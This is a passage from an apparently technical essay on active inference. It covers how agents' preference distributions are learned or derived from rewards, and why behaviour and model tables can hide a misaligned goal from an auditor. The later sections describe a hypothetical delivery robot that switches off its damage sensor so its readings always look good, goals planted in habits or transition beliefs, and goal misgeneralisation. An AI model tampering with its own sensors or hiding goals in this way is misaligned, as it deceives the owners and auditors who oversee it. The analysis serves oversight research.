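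*Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) reports a similar effect in simulated agents with bodily needs such as hunger and thirst. The rule these agents use to learn A does not include preferences, but changing the preferences still changed what they learned. An agent committed to relieving one need visited a narrower range of bodily states, and its beliefs about the levels it rarely visited stayed close to their starting values.

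The preferences in these two studies did not come from counts. If they had, the narrower experience would also have shaped the next set of preferences. The robot on route 1 has this problem because it collects no outcomes from route 2. Its counts cannot show whether experience there would have led it to prefer a higher share of intact parcels.

### Fitting an expert's demonstrations

A designer who cannot write down a goal may still be able to show the agent someone achieving it. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, developed a method for this because they found fixed preferences inefficient in tasks such as MountainCar, where a car in a valley must back away from a flag on a hill to gather enough speed to reach it. Designers who set preferences by hand often centre them on the goal at every time step, which penalises the car whenever it backs away.

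Shin and colleagues instead trained a neural network on 5,000 pairs of consecutive observations from expert runs. Given the present observation, the network predicts what the expert would observe next, and the agent uses this prediction as its preference distribution. At each step, the agent receives

R = ln C(next observation | present observation) + epistemic value

and a reinforcement learning algorithm learns to maximise the total over time. The first part is high when the agent's next observation is one that the expert would probably have had.

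These preferences are therefore evidence of how the expert behaved. Shin and colleagues took the expert demonstrations from a public collection of trained reinforcement learning agents, so the preferences reflect those programs' habits and only indirectly the rewards that shaped them. The network also learns each step of the behaviour but not its purpose. When the car should back up, the preferred next position is farther from the flag, and an auditor who checked the preferences at that moment could easily conclude that the goal was to avoid the flag. The preferences also change with every observation, so an auditor can't read them from a single table.

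The researchers tested the method on MountainCar, CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm), averaging the results over 50 runs. They report that learned preferences worked better than hand-set ones, especially on MountainCar. However, the numbers they use for the experimental settings in their discussion do not match those in their table, which makes the comparison hard to verify. They could not make the comparison on Acrobot because they found no clear way to define a hand-set preference there, which supports learning preferences from an expert.

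Shin and colleagues then compared their method with two established ones. Behavioural cloning copies the expert's actions directly, and maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain them. Their method did better than inverse reinforcement learning on MountainCar and CartPole. It roughly equalled behavioural cloning on MountainCar but did worse on CartPole. They concede that they tested only fairly simple environments, that learning was unstable, and that performance depended on the reinforcement learning algorithm.

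An imperfect expert causes a further problem because the agent learns the expert's failures along with the successes. Suppose a courier delivers only 80 per cent of parcels intact because the van has poor suspension, and the robot learns from the courier's record a preference of 0.8 for intact parcels and 0.2 for damaged ones. The robot's original beliefs about route 1 are correct, and it can also take the third road, which is always clear.

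| | Route 1 | Third road |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of an intact parcel | 0.875 | 0.95 |
| G under the designer's preferences | 0.232 | 0.215 |
| Risk under the courier's preferences | 0.020 | 0.094 |
| G under the courier's preferences | 0.248 | 0.292 |

With the designer's preferences, the robot takes the third road. With preferences learned from the courier, it takes route 1 and damages more parcels, because delivering 87.5 per cent of parcels intact is closer to the courier's record than delivering 95 per cent intact. The robot has treated the courier's damage rate as part of the goal. Nobody who watched the courier would have described the goal that way, but the record contains what happened without marking which outcomes the courier regretted.

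Learned preferences also depend on the amount of data. *Optimizing Neurorobot Policy under Limited Demonstration Data through Preference Regret* (2026) considers a robot with few demonstrations. If the delivery robot had seen only 20 of the courier's deliveries, its estimate of the 80 per cent would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and its preferences would reflect chance variation in those 20 trips as well as the courier's habits.

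### Converting rewards into log preferences

A designer who already has a reward function can use it to set the preferences without observing an expert or letting the agent gather experience. Mazzaglia and colleagues describe the usual conversion, which puts reward in place of utility, so that the log preference for an outcome equals its reward up to a constant. The preferences then record the reward signal, so they omit anything its author forgot to include. Mazzaglia and colleagues caution that the approach works well only in well-engineered environments, because good reward functions are not naturally available. Torresan and colleagues add that whether an agent given preferences this way has intermediate goals depends on whether the reward function gives reward along the way or only at the end.

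The conversion also makes the units of the reward matter. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged in reinforcement learning, but in active inference it changes how much pragmatic value weighs against epistemic value. Suppose a customer pays the delivery robot £1 for an intact parcel and nothing for a damaged one. Under the robot's original beliefs, the probability of an intact parcel is 0.225 higher on route 1. If the designer enters the reward in pence, route 1's pragmatic value is 22.5 nats higher than route 2's. If the designer enters it in pounds, the advantage is 0.225 nats, which still exceeds route 2's advantage of 0.180 nats in epistemic value. If the designer then halves all rewards, route 1's advantage falls to 0.113 nats and route 2 has the lower G, even though the customer's offer has not changed.

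Sajid and colleagues had to choose such a scale for the frozen lake. In their main simulations, they set the log preference to 4 nats for the Frisbee and −4 nats for the hole, which makes the Frisbee about 3,000 times as probable as the hole under the agent's preferences. In a separate experiment, they represented a reward of −100 as a log preference of −ln 5, or about −1.6 nats. An auditor therefore needs both the log preference and the conversion rule to work out the size of the original reward.

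That separate experiment also shows what happens when a reward function leaves something out. The researchers changed the rewards for the Frisbee and the hole, converted them into preferences, and ran 100 agents for 100 episodes each, with at most 15 moves per episode. An agent scored 100 for reaching the Frisbee.

| Reward for the Frisbee | Reward for the hole | Average score | Average number of moves |
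|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 44.0 | 8.7 |
| 0 | −100 | 0 | 15 |
| 100 | 0 | 99.5 | 3.1 |
| 100 | −100 | 99.5 | 3.0 |

With a penalty for the hole and no reward for the Frisbee, the agents never reached the Frisbee. Their model allowed the hole to be in either of two squares, with the Frisbee in the other. Since they had no preference for reaching the Frisbee, they avoided both squares until time ran out. Agents with no preferences did better, reaching the Frisbee in 44 per cent of episodes. Two reinforcement learning agents with the same rewards also scored zero, so the problem came from the reward function and was carried over when the rewards were converted into preferences.

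## Why the same choices fit more than one breakdown

An auditor who cannot inspect a robot's tables has to infer its beliefs and preferences from its choices, and different combinations of the two can produce the same choices. Even when the auditor can inspect the tables, a single value of expected free energy (G) can support more than one explanation.

### A mistaken robot and a robot that wants damage

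Suppose a company runs two delivery robots. The mistaken robot, from the earlier examples, prefers intact parcels and believes route 1 is clear on 90 per cent of trips, when the true figure is 40 per cent. The damage-seeking robot has the correct figure in its model but has reversed preferences, with 0.1 for an intact parcel and 0.9 for a damaged one. Their models agree about everything else.

| | Mistaken robot, route 1 | Mistaken robot, route 2 | Damage-seeking robot, route 1 | Damage-seeking robot, route 2 |
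|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.003 | 0.227 | 0.511 | 0.886 |
| Ambiguity | 0.229 | 0.319 | 0.380 | 0.319 |
| Epistemic value | 0.148 | 0.328 | 0.313 | 0.328 |
| Pragmatic value | −0.380 | −0.874 | −1.204 | −1.534 |
| G | 0.232 | 0.546 | 0.890 | 1.205 |

Route 1 has the lower G for both robots, by 0.314 nats for the mistaken one and 0.315 for the damage-seeking one. With a precision γ of 1, each takes route 1 with a probability of 0.578. An observer would need to watch about 40 million trips for the difference in how often they choose it to reach two standard errors. Raising the damage-seeking robot's preference for an intact parcel from 0.1 to 0.1004 would remove that difference.

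Many other robots would behave in the same way. Write E₁ and E₂ for the epistemic values of the two routes, and q₁ and q₂ for the predicted probabilities of an intact parcel. Then

G(route 2) − G(route 1) = E₁ − E₂ + (q₁ − q₂) ln[ C(intact) / C(damaged) ]

For almost any belief about route 1, an observer can solve this equation for a preference that gives the same gap of 0.314 nats.

| Believed probability that route 1 is clear | Preference for an intact parcel that produces the same choices |
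|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 |
| 0.7 | 0.99 |
| 0.6 | None |
| 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 |

At 0.6 the two routes look the same to the robot, so no preference could make it favour one of them. Above 0.6 the robot must want intact parcels to choose as it does, and below 0.6 it must want damaged ones. The observer therefore has to know what the robot believes to tell even which outcome it wants. If the observer makes the natural assumption that a delivery robot knows its own roads, they will infer that the mistaken robot has a preference of 0.10 for an intact parcel and wrongly conclude that it was trying to damage parcels.

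### Inferring preferences from behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which concerns machines meant to learn what humans want. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. An observer who knows the person's behaviour π and the environment perfectly looks for pairs (p, R) that satisfy p(R) = π. Every possible reward function belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward is. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function, and more observation would not help because the observer can already predict every action.

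Choosing the simplest pair may not give the observer a sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair, and find that some of the simplest pairs are useless. One has a reward that is always zero and a planner that ignores it. Another has a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Every sensible pair (p, R) also has a counterpart, (−p, −R), which is about as simple because reversing both the planner and the reward takes very little extra code. These results assume a reasonable programming language, and the further claim that sensible pairs are more complex than the useless ones is a conjecture.

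Swapping the robot's preferences of 0.9 and 0.1 also reverses the sign of its reward, since only the difference in utility matters. But both robots minimise G, so the damage-seeking robot does not need a planner that works against its own reward. They make the same choices because the difference in their beliefs offsets the difference in their preferences. An observer who prefers simple explanations might even pick the wrong robot, because the damage-seeking robot's choices can be explained without a false belief.

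The complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, relates choices to beliefs. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. Under fairly general conditions, every admissible rule is optimal for some prior belief, or is a limit of rules that are. For a robot that maximises only expected utility, taking route 1 is optimal under any belief above 0.6 if it wants intact parcels, and under any belief below 0.6 if it wants damaged ones.

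The theorem does not show that every choice can be explained by some belief. Suppose the robot could hand the parcel to a courier that it knows delivers 97 per cent of parcels intact. At most 95 per cent arrive intact by route 1, even if the road is always clear, so no belief about the road could make route 1 the better choice for a robot that wants intact parcels. If the robot still took route 1, the observer could infer that it wanted something else or was planning badly. An observer can learn more from choices like this than from the choice between routes 1 and 2.

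### Estimating beliefs and preferences together

Researchers have tried to estimate an agent's preferences and limitations together. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans and colleagues that uses Bayesian inference to identify both preferences and particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. In other work they cite, agents playing simple economic games infer how far ahead their opponents plan and how impulsive they are. These methods make progress by limiting the kinds of planner the observer considers.

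An observer could try something similar with the two robots by making each choose between route 2 and the third road, which is always clear. With γ = 1, the mistaken robot would take the third road with probability 0.58, and the damage-seeking robot with probability 0.27. Forty such choices would usually be enough to tell them apart. Once the observer knew which outcome a robot wanted, the robot's choices between routes 1 and 2 would reveal what it believed about route 1.

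However, this works only if the observer already knows what the robots believe about route 2 and the third road. A robot that wanted damage and believed that the third road was clear on only 39 per cent of trips would take that road as often as the mistaken robot does. Each new road gives the observer another choice to learn from, but also another belief to estimate. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that current methods can work well on well-specified problems, but conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a likely reward or a roughly rational planner, which observations alone cannot provide. A joint estimate of beliefs and preferences can therefore be no more reliable than the assumptions used to separate them.

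### Behavioural equivalence

Da Costa and colleagues claim in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* that active inference can describe a wide range of agents, including many that do not compute G. Any reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions is "behaviourally equivalent" to an active inference agent with some implicit model of predictions and preferences. They assume that the agent and its environment evolve together as a random process with countably many possible histories, and that a detailed enough history of the environment determines everything the agent observes and does.

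Their derivation starts from one probability distribution over everything that could happen to the agent and its environment. The agent's predictions are this distribution given a course of action, and its preferences are the same distribution before any action is fixed. So an implicit preference in this sense is what the agent is likely to bring about.

This definition gives the two robots the same preferences. Half of the parcels on route 1 arrive intact, and 65 per cent on route 2. Each robot takes route 1 on about 58 per cent of trips, so it delivers about 56 per cent of its parcels intact and has an implicit preference of 0.56 for an intact parcel. That figure describes their behaviour correctly but matches neither the 0.9 in one preference table nor the 0.1 in the other.

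Da Costa and colleagues also show two different objectives producing the same behaviour. In their T-maze, one arm pays $1,000 per time step and the other costs $1,000, and the agent has two moves. An active inference agent goes to the cue and then collects the money. An agent that maximises expected reward makes its first move at random, because every location pays zero on average. If the designer adds a $1 penalty for staying in the middle and raises the loss to $1,001, the first move costs 50 cents on average in either arm, $1 in the middle and nothing at the cue, so the reward-maximising agent behaves exactly as the active inference agent did. Explaining the trip to the cue as curiosity would therefore be right for the active inference agent but wrong for the reward-maximising one.

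The researchers do not recommend adjusting rewards in this way, because it is difficult in complex environments and can have unexpected effects. They prefer active inference partly because "all differences in behaviour are explicit in differences in world model". But very different world models can also produce almost identical behaviour, as they do in the two robots.

### What access to the model adds

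An auditor with access to the tables can tell the robots apart. In B, the probability that route 1 is clear is 0.9 for one robot and 0.4 for the other, and C shows which outcome each one prefers. This is an advantage over watching behaviour, at least when C contains all of an agent's goals.

However, the auditor needs the tables themselves, because the values of the terms may not be enough. The damage-seeking robot's four values for route 1 are the same as those the mistaken robot would report if it had the correct belief about the road. Half of the parcels on this route arrive intact, and an even split is as far from preferences of 0.9 and 0.1 as it is from 0.1 and 0.9. An auditor who saw only these four values could not tell whether the robot preferred intact or damaged parcels.

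### One total and two explanations

Even when an auditor can inspect every table in the model, the mistaken robot's choice still has two explanations. One uses risk and ambiguity and involves no trade-off, while the other describes a trade-off between pragmatic and epistemic value. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) calls the pragmatic and epistemic form a "complementary interpretation" of expected free energy. Van Oostrum and colleagues prove that the totals agree, but their proof does not settle which explanation the auditor should give.

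The explanations differ because they put the entropy of the predicted outcomes in different places. This entropy measures how unsure the robot is about whether the parcel will arrive intact. G equals ambiguity minus pragmatic value minus this entropy.

| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus pragmatic value | 0.380 | 0.874 | Favours route 1 by 0.494 |
| Entropy of predicted outcomes | 0.377 | 0.647 | Favours route 2 by 0.271 |
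| Ambiguity | 0.229 | 0.319 | Favours route 1 by 0.091 |

Combining the entropy with pragmatic value gives risk, which favours route 1 by 0.224 nats. Combining it with ambiguity gives epistemic value, which favours route 2 by 0.180 nats. A programmer may have coded only one form, but replacing it with the other would never change a choice, so the code does not show which explanation is right. An auditor can avoid the problem by asking for the entropy, pragmatic value and ambiguity separately.

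### Preferences over outcomes or over states

Other versions of G do not have the same total. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues) compares four forms from the literature. Two are the forms above, with preferences over outcomes. Another measures risk over hidden states, and the last rewrites that form in terms of the entropy of the predicted states and an "expected energy". The entropy term favors policies that keep many states within reach, so an auditor could also explain a choice that way.

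G with preferences over states is never lower than G with preferences over outcomes, provided both use the same observation table A. The two are equal if each observation reveals the hidden state exactly. A parcel does not reveal for certain whether the road was clear, so the two values differ for the delivery robot.

To compare them, the designer needs preferences over roads that match the preferences over parcels. A preference of 0.933 for a clear road does this, since 0.933 × 0.95 + 0.067 × 0.20 = 0.9. The table below uses the robot's original beliefs and includes the third road.

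| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Third road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk over outcomes | 0.003 | 0.227 | 0.017 |
| Risk over states | 0.008 | 0.452 | 0.069 |
| Ambiguity | 0.229 | 0.319 | 0.199 |
| G with preferences over outcomes | 0.232 | 0.546 | 0.215 |
| G with preferences over states | 0.237 | 0.771 | 0.268 |

The robot favours the third road when its preferences are over outcomes. When it has the matching preferences over states, it favours route 1, because a road that is always clear is further from its target of 0.933. Champion and colleagues leave open whether the choice between these versions affects behaviour, and in this example it does. An auditor who sees a term labelled "risk" therefore needs to check whether it covers outcomes or states.

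Not every preference over outcomes has a matching preference over states. If Cₒ lists the preferences over outcomes and Cₛ the preferences over states, Champion and colleagues show that the shared table A requires

Cₒ = A Cₛ

In one example, each state produces its own typical observation with probability 0.6 and the other observation with probability 0.4. If the agent's preferences over the two observations are 0.8 and 0.2, the equation gives preferences of 2 and −1 over the states, which cannot be probabilities.

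For the delivery robot, the preference for an intact parcel has to lie between 0.20, the survival rate on a blocked road, and 0.95, the rate on a clear one. The damage-seeking robot's preference of 0.1 falls outside this range. But the restriction would be a poor way to screen out bad goals, because it would also rule out a preference for 99 per cent of parcels to arrive intact, while allowing preferences of 0.3 for intact and 0.7 for damaged. Champion and colleagues say that the restriction matters only when an agent needs both kinds of preference. Both of the company's robots have preferences over outcomes alone, so both are possible.

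The researchers also leave open whether preferences learned by counting satisfy the restriction. If the robot's A is correct, its long-run preferences will satisfy it, because between 20 and 95 per cent of parcels arrive intact on every road. But a short run of bad luck can still produce preferences that violate it. With starting counts of 1 and 1, ten damaged parcels in a row would lower the preference for an intact parcel to 1/12, or about 0.08.

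### Disagreement about the definition of G

No agreed derivation establishes any of these versions as correct. Champion and colleagues report that the literature justifies the version over states by assuming that the agent will reach its preferred states. That version yields only two of the four forms. The version over outcomes yields all four, but its only justification is its intuitive appeal.

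Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, question whether G follows from free energy minimisation. They derive what they consider the natural extension of variational free energy to future observations, and find that minimising it discourages exploration. G equals this quantity minus the expected information gain. Their result challenges the common argument for G, which is that agents minimise variational free energy now and so must also minimise the free energy they expect in future. If they are right, an agent is curious because its designer chose an objective that rewards information, and an auditor cannot explain that curiosity by saying that the agent minimises free energy.

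Millidge and colleagues propose another objective, the free energy of the expected future, which measures the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the one it desires, and includes a term for information gain. They build the desired future from preferences over outcomes in a way that makes this divergence equal to the risk over outcomes alone. The delivery robot would then choose route 1, with a risk of 0.003, over the third road, with a risk of 0.017. They describe the versions of G over outcomes and over states as mathematically equivalent, but in the delivery robot example the two can rank the same roads differently.

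Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, compare planning objectives by starting from the variational free energy of a model that includes preferences. Minimising this by itself can make an agent too optimistic, because its beliefs about the future may assume lucky events that its actions cannot bring about. They correct this by adding the entropy of the action given the present state. To plan with the full G, they make three further changes:

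- subtract the entropy of the next state given the present state and action;
- add twice the entropy of the observation given the state and the model's parameters;
- subtract the entropy of the observation given the state alone.

One of the two copies in the middle line is ambiguity. The other combines with the last line to give novelty.

The experiments tested five methods in three grid worlds, with 1,000 episodes for each result. In Frozen Lake, the agent can switch on a scanner that makes all later observations more reliable. In RockSample, it can check rocks of unknown quality from a distance, sample them for a reward or a penalty, or leave for a fixed reward of 1. In Wumpus World, it has to avoid hidden dangers, and a scan improves its observations for one step.

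| Method | Success on Frozen Lake | Average reward on RockSample | Success on Wumpus World |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Correction for optimism only | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Risk | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Earlier active inference method, without novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| Full G | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

The two active inference methods perform equally well on Frozen Lake, where scanning reduces ambiguity, so an observer could not tell from their success rates that one ignores novelty. On RockSample, a check affects only one reading, so its value lies in novelty, and only the agent with the full G checks any rocks. The other four methods have different objectives but all go straight to the exit.

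Nuijten and colleagues conclude that the terms for observations account for most of the advantage. But their reward-seeking methods do not consider how a reading would change later choices. RockSample is a standard test for planners that do consider this, and such a planner would check the rocks only for the reward. An auditor who saw an agent check a rock would therefore need to know both its objective and its tables to tell whether it valued the information for its own sake.

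## How a misaligned goal can sit in a visible preference distribution

An auditor who can print every number in a robot's preference distribution, C, can still miss a misaligned goal, meaning one that leads the robot towards results its owner does not want. This can happen if the auditor misunderstands what the numbers refer to or looks for the goal in the wrong table. The robot does not have to conceal the goal. Concealment would require a model of the auditor and a reason to influence what the auditor believes, and the delivery robot has no variable for an auditor.

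### A sensor reading in place of the outcome

So far, "intact" has meant the condition of the parcel. A real robot would have only a reading, for example from a shock sensor on the box, and its preferences of 0.9 and 0.1 would be over readings. Suppose the robot can switch the sensor off before it takes route 1, that the reading then stays at "intact" whatever happens, and that the robot's model represents this correctly.

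| | Route 1, sensor on | Third road, sensor on | Route 1, sensor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels that arrive intact | 87.5% | 95% | 87.5% |
| Predicted probability of the reading "intact" | 0.875 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Risk | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.105 |
| Ambiguity | 0.229 | 0.199 | 0 |
| G | 0.232 | 0.215 | 0.105 |

Switching the sensor off has the lowest expected free energy (G) by a wide margin. Its risk is higher than that of the other plans, because it makes "intact" certain and so overshoots the preferred probability of 0.9, but its ambiguity is zero because the reading is "intact" whatever the state of the road. An auditor could mistake this for caution, since the robot seems to have chosen the plan with the most predictable result. C still contains exactly what the designer wrote. The evidence of tampering is in A, the table of observation probabilities, where "intact" has a probability of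 1 on both clear and blocked roads once the sensor is off.

Preferences over readings are common in practice. Torresan and colleagues note that larger active inference agents often receive the environment's reward as one of their observations, and that designers mark high-reward observations as preferred. Anything that produced a high reading would satisfy such an agent's preferences.

A designer could define the preferences over hidden states instead. *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) describes an agent of this kind, which acts on its beliefs about future states and uses observations only to correct those beliefs. If the delivery robot preferred the state "parcel intact" and knew that the switch does not protect the parcel, it would have no reason to use the switch. But the robot could still go wrong if its model did not represent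 the switch's effect on the reading and it learned its transition table, B, from the states it inferred. It would infer an intact parcel after every trip with the sensor off, and gradually learn that switching off the sensor protects parcels. C would specify the right outcome, but the robot would still pursue the proxy because of what it had learned in B.

### Probabilities that round to zero

G depends on the logarithms of preferences, so a table of rounded probabilities can hide large differences in those logarithms. Preferences of 0.001 and 0.000001 both print as 0.00 at two decimal places, yet their logarithms differ by ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

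Suppose the robot's outcomes include a collision with a pedestrian. On a shortcut, 98 per cent of trips end with an intact parcel, 1 per cent with a damaged one and 1 per cent with a collision. The third road has no collisions and delivers 95 per cent of parcels intact. Two robots have preferences that both print as 0.90 for intact, 0.10 for damaged and 0.00 for a collision. Each plan leads to a single known road state, so G equals minus the pragmatic value.

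| | Robot with 0.001 for a collision | Robot with 0.000001 for a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Log preference for a collision | −6.9 | −13.8 |
| G for the third road | 0.216 | 0.215 |
| G for the shortcut | 0.195 | 0.264 |
| Better plan by its own figures | Shortcut | Third road |

The robots rank the plans in opposite orders, and the ranking changes at a preference of about 0.00014. An auditor who printed log preferences would see the difference at once. The gap matters most for rare and serious outcomes, which a designer is likely to give a very small number without thinking much about its size.

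Rounding can also hide a positive preference. If C covers 10,000 outcomes and the agent is indifferent among them, each has a preference of 0.0001. Raising one of them to 0.003 gives it 30 times the preference of any other, an advantage of 3.4 nats, but every entry in the table still rounds to zero.

### Preferences over states that have no names

Pepper's preference for category 25 was hard to interpret because the agent's learned states had no names. A learned goal can also change meaning while its place in the model stays the same.

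Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience*, built an agent that moves through a maze with nine wells. A reward appears at four of them in a fixed order, A, B, C, D and then A again, and the four wells change from one block of trials to the next. The lower level of the agent's model represents 105 locations, and the upper level represents progress through the sequence. A table between them, which the researchers call a grounding likelihood, links each abstract goal to a location. The agent uses this table to turn the upper level's next goal into a preference at the lower level.

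In the first block, goal A is the upper left well. In the second, A is the upper centre well, and the upper left well is goal C. An auditor inspecting only the upper level would see the same cycle of goals in both blocks, though the agent was heading for different wells. This flexibility also makes the agent useful. One version learned the sequence from a single block and came close to the best possible reward in the other 39, relearning only the grounding table each time.

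In a harder version of the task, two different goals share one well, so knowing the well doesn't identify the goal either. Another version of the agent keeps several grounding tables and adds a new one when its observations become too improbable under those it has. To interpret that agent's goal, an auditor would need to know which table it was using at the time. Van de Maele and colleagues wanted to explain how animals generalise, and all the agent's goals led to the intended rewards. But the same arrangement could attach an acceptable-looking abstract goal to an unacceptable place.

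### Preferences that change over time

An agent may have a separate preference distribution for each time step or context, so a printout of the one in use shows only part of what the agent seeks. Torresan and colleagues compared such agents with agents that had one fixed distribution. In the grid of nine squares, the agents started in the top left corner and had four moves to reach the bottom right. Only 6 of the 256 possible plans succeed.

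The researchers varied two features of the agent's preferences. Hard preferences put nearly all the probability on one square, while soft preferences spread it according to distance from the target. Shaped preferences set a different target for each step, and unshaped ones used the final goal at every step.

| Preferences | Performance over 200 episodes |
|---|---|
| Hard and shaped | All ten agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards |
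| Soft and shaped | Slower to learn, with occasional failures even after the main learning phase |
| Hard and unshaped | A sharp drop at about episode 50, then at least 60 per cent of agents succeeding in most episodes |
| Soft and unshaped | A deeper drop at the same point, then marginally better than hard and unshaped overall |

At a shaped agent's first move, the preference distribution for that move favours a square next to the start. An auditor who saw only that distribution would conclude that the agent's goal was to move one square and stop. The agents in this grid planned four steps ahead, so the final goal affected their calculations from the first move. But a robot that planned four hours ahead and had an unusual preference for the twentieth hour would not use that preference until the sixteenth. Before then, neither its behaviour nor the breakdowns of its expected free energy would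 reveal the preference, although a complete printout of C would include it.

Torresan and colleagues also found that unshaped agents assigned low risk to some plans that did not reach the goal. The agents had rarely tried these plans and were very unsure where they led. Suppose C puts 0.92 on the goal and 0.01 on each of the other eight squares. The risk at each step is 4.61 nats if the agent is certain of landing on a wrong square, 0.08 if it is certain of landing on the goal, and 1.91 if it has no idea where it will land. A successful plan passes through three wrong squares before the goal, for a total risk of 13.90 nats. A plan whose result is completely unknown at all four steps has a total risk of only 7.62 nats. With a separate target for each step, the successful plan's total would fall to 0.33 nats.

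An auditor who compared these figures might infer that the agent was drawn to wherever the unfamiliar plans led, a goal that C does not contain. Torresan and colleagues interpret the effect as an implicit drive to explore that comes from the risk term. They add that the agents avoided complete failure only because they chose actions by summing the probabilities of many plans rather than following the most probable one.

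### Goals outside the preference distribution

Tables other than C can also steer an agent. The general rule for choosing a policy starts from a prior probability for each policy, and Torresan and colleagues describe using G to set that prior as one of the key steps in active inference. The mathematics also permits other priors, including habits (E) that multiply the probabilities derived from G.

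The delivery robot's habits can have the same effect on its choice of route as a wish to damage parcels, even when its preference distribution C is exactly what the designer intended. Suppose the robot has its original beliefs and its preference of 0.9 for an intact parcel, but its habits give weights of 0.27 to route 1 and 0.73 to route 2. With a precision γ of 1, it takes route 1 with probability 0.34. A robot with the damage-seeking robot's preferences and habits that weight both routes equally would also take route 1 with probability 0.34.

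A habit is a narrower goal than a preference because it attaches to particular plans. The robot's habits would not affect whether it chose a new road until someone gave that road a weight, whereas a preference for damage would affect its choice of any road. The difference shrinks if the prior over policies comes from a trained network that can score plans that were not in its training data, since such a network could favour a type of result as generally as C does.

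A goal can also be built into the transition beliefs. Someone who wanted the robot to use route 2, perhaps because it passes a particular shop, could leave C alone and set the probability of a clear road there to 0.95. Route 2 would then have the lower G, and the explanation would be that route 2 delivers more parcels intact. If the person also entered the belief as if it were based on millions of trips, experience would hardly change it. To the auditor, this would look like a mistake about the road, and it might look the same as an honest one, since an agent can also be very confident for innocent reasons.

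### Whether preferences are desires or beliefs

Some versions of the theory explain all action by putting goals into beliefs about the world. In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum distinguish two theories that they think other writers have treated as one. They compare both with the view, named after David Hume, that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. When a belief does not match the world, the belief should change, but a desire that does not match the world gives the agent a reason to change the world.

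In the "optimistic" version, an agent has only predictions, some of which favour the agent and resist revision. A hungry animal in a dark room predicts a full stomach, the prediction fails, and the animal removes the error by leaving to find food. This works only if the animal's expectations are systematically wrong about how favourable its environment is. The philosopher Andy Clark defends a view of this sort, in which desires are predictions over various time scales. Under such a theory, an auditor would have no separate preference table to read, because the agent's goals would be mixed in with its beliefs about the world.

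Junker and colleagues argue that the version that uses expected free energy is different because C acts as a desire. The agent measures plans against C, which can stay the same while the agent learns A and B. They imagine an agent that prefers to see red but finds only blue wherever it goes. It learns that its world is blue and still prefers red. If C were an ordinary belief about what the agent will see, the agent would have to give that belief up.

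Other theorists resist the distinction. Junker and colleagues quote a 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, which treats a preference for a course of action as a belief about what the agent will do and encounter. Junker and colleagues reply that "belief" here is a technical term for any probability distribution, so calling a preference a belief does not settle what the distribution does. They find support in a 2022 paper by Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer, who argue that some terms in the expected free energy formalism work as desires do in everyday psychology. That paper examines whether the theory is compatible with everyday talk of desires, while Junker and colleagues are more concerned with how an agent could learn what to value. Yon, Heyes and Press, in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, similarly warn that theories based only on minimising the mismatch between expectation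 and reality may leave important parts of behaviour unexplained.

The separation between preferences and beliefs is weakest when an agent learns its preferences. If it learns C by counting outcomes, it updates its preferences with the same arithmetic as its beliefs. Junker and colleagues describe a diner in a village with one restaurant who orders at random, happens to have spaghetti slightly more often, and ends up eating it for life. The diner will both expect spaghetti and like it, and they see no way for such an agent to learn to like one thing while expecting another. They conclude that preferences need a separate learning rule.

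An auditor can learn more from how a parameter is updated than from its name. A parameter that experience can never change may act as a goal even if it is in B. If a parameter in C changes with experience, it may record only what the agent is used to.

### Whether a complete listing leaves anything hidden

A defender of the breakdown can object that none of these goals is hidden. The switched-off sensor is in A, the habits are in E, the bias about route 2 is in B, and the preference for the twentieth hour is in a table that the auditor could have printed. On this view, the remedy is a more thorough audit. Torresan and colleagues are similarly hopeful, writing that specifying the preference distribution offers a transparent way to design behaviour.

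The objection holds for several of the cases. Log preferences reveal that the robot accepts collisions, and tables for every time step and context reveal a goal that is not yet active. An auditor who asks for E along with C will find the odd habits. In these cases the relevant information was either not displayed or overlooked, and better software would fix most of these problems.

The remaining cases are harder, because a listing gives values without showing what they refer to. The A matrix links hidden states to observations, and in the maze agent the grounding table links abstract goals to locations, which the model in turn links to tile colours. Every such chain ends at an observation. No table in the model connects the reading "intact" to the actual parcel, since the agent has access only to the reading. An auditor who has examined the whole model would therefore still need to open some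 parcels to check whether the readings are correct.

### Learned goals that diverge after training

Experiments in reinforcement learning provide evidence that an agent can seem to share its designer's goal throughout training and later pursue a different one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) report what they describe as the first demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They use the term goal misgeneralisation for an agent that keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them for the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new environment, which excludes failures due to incompetence.

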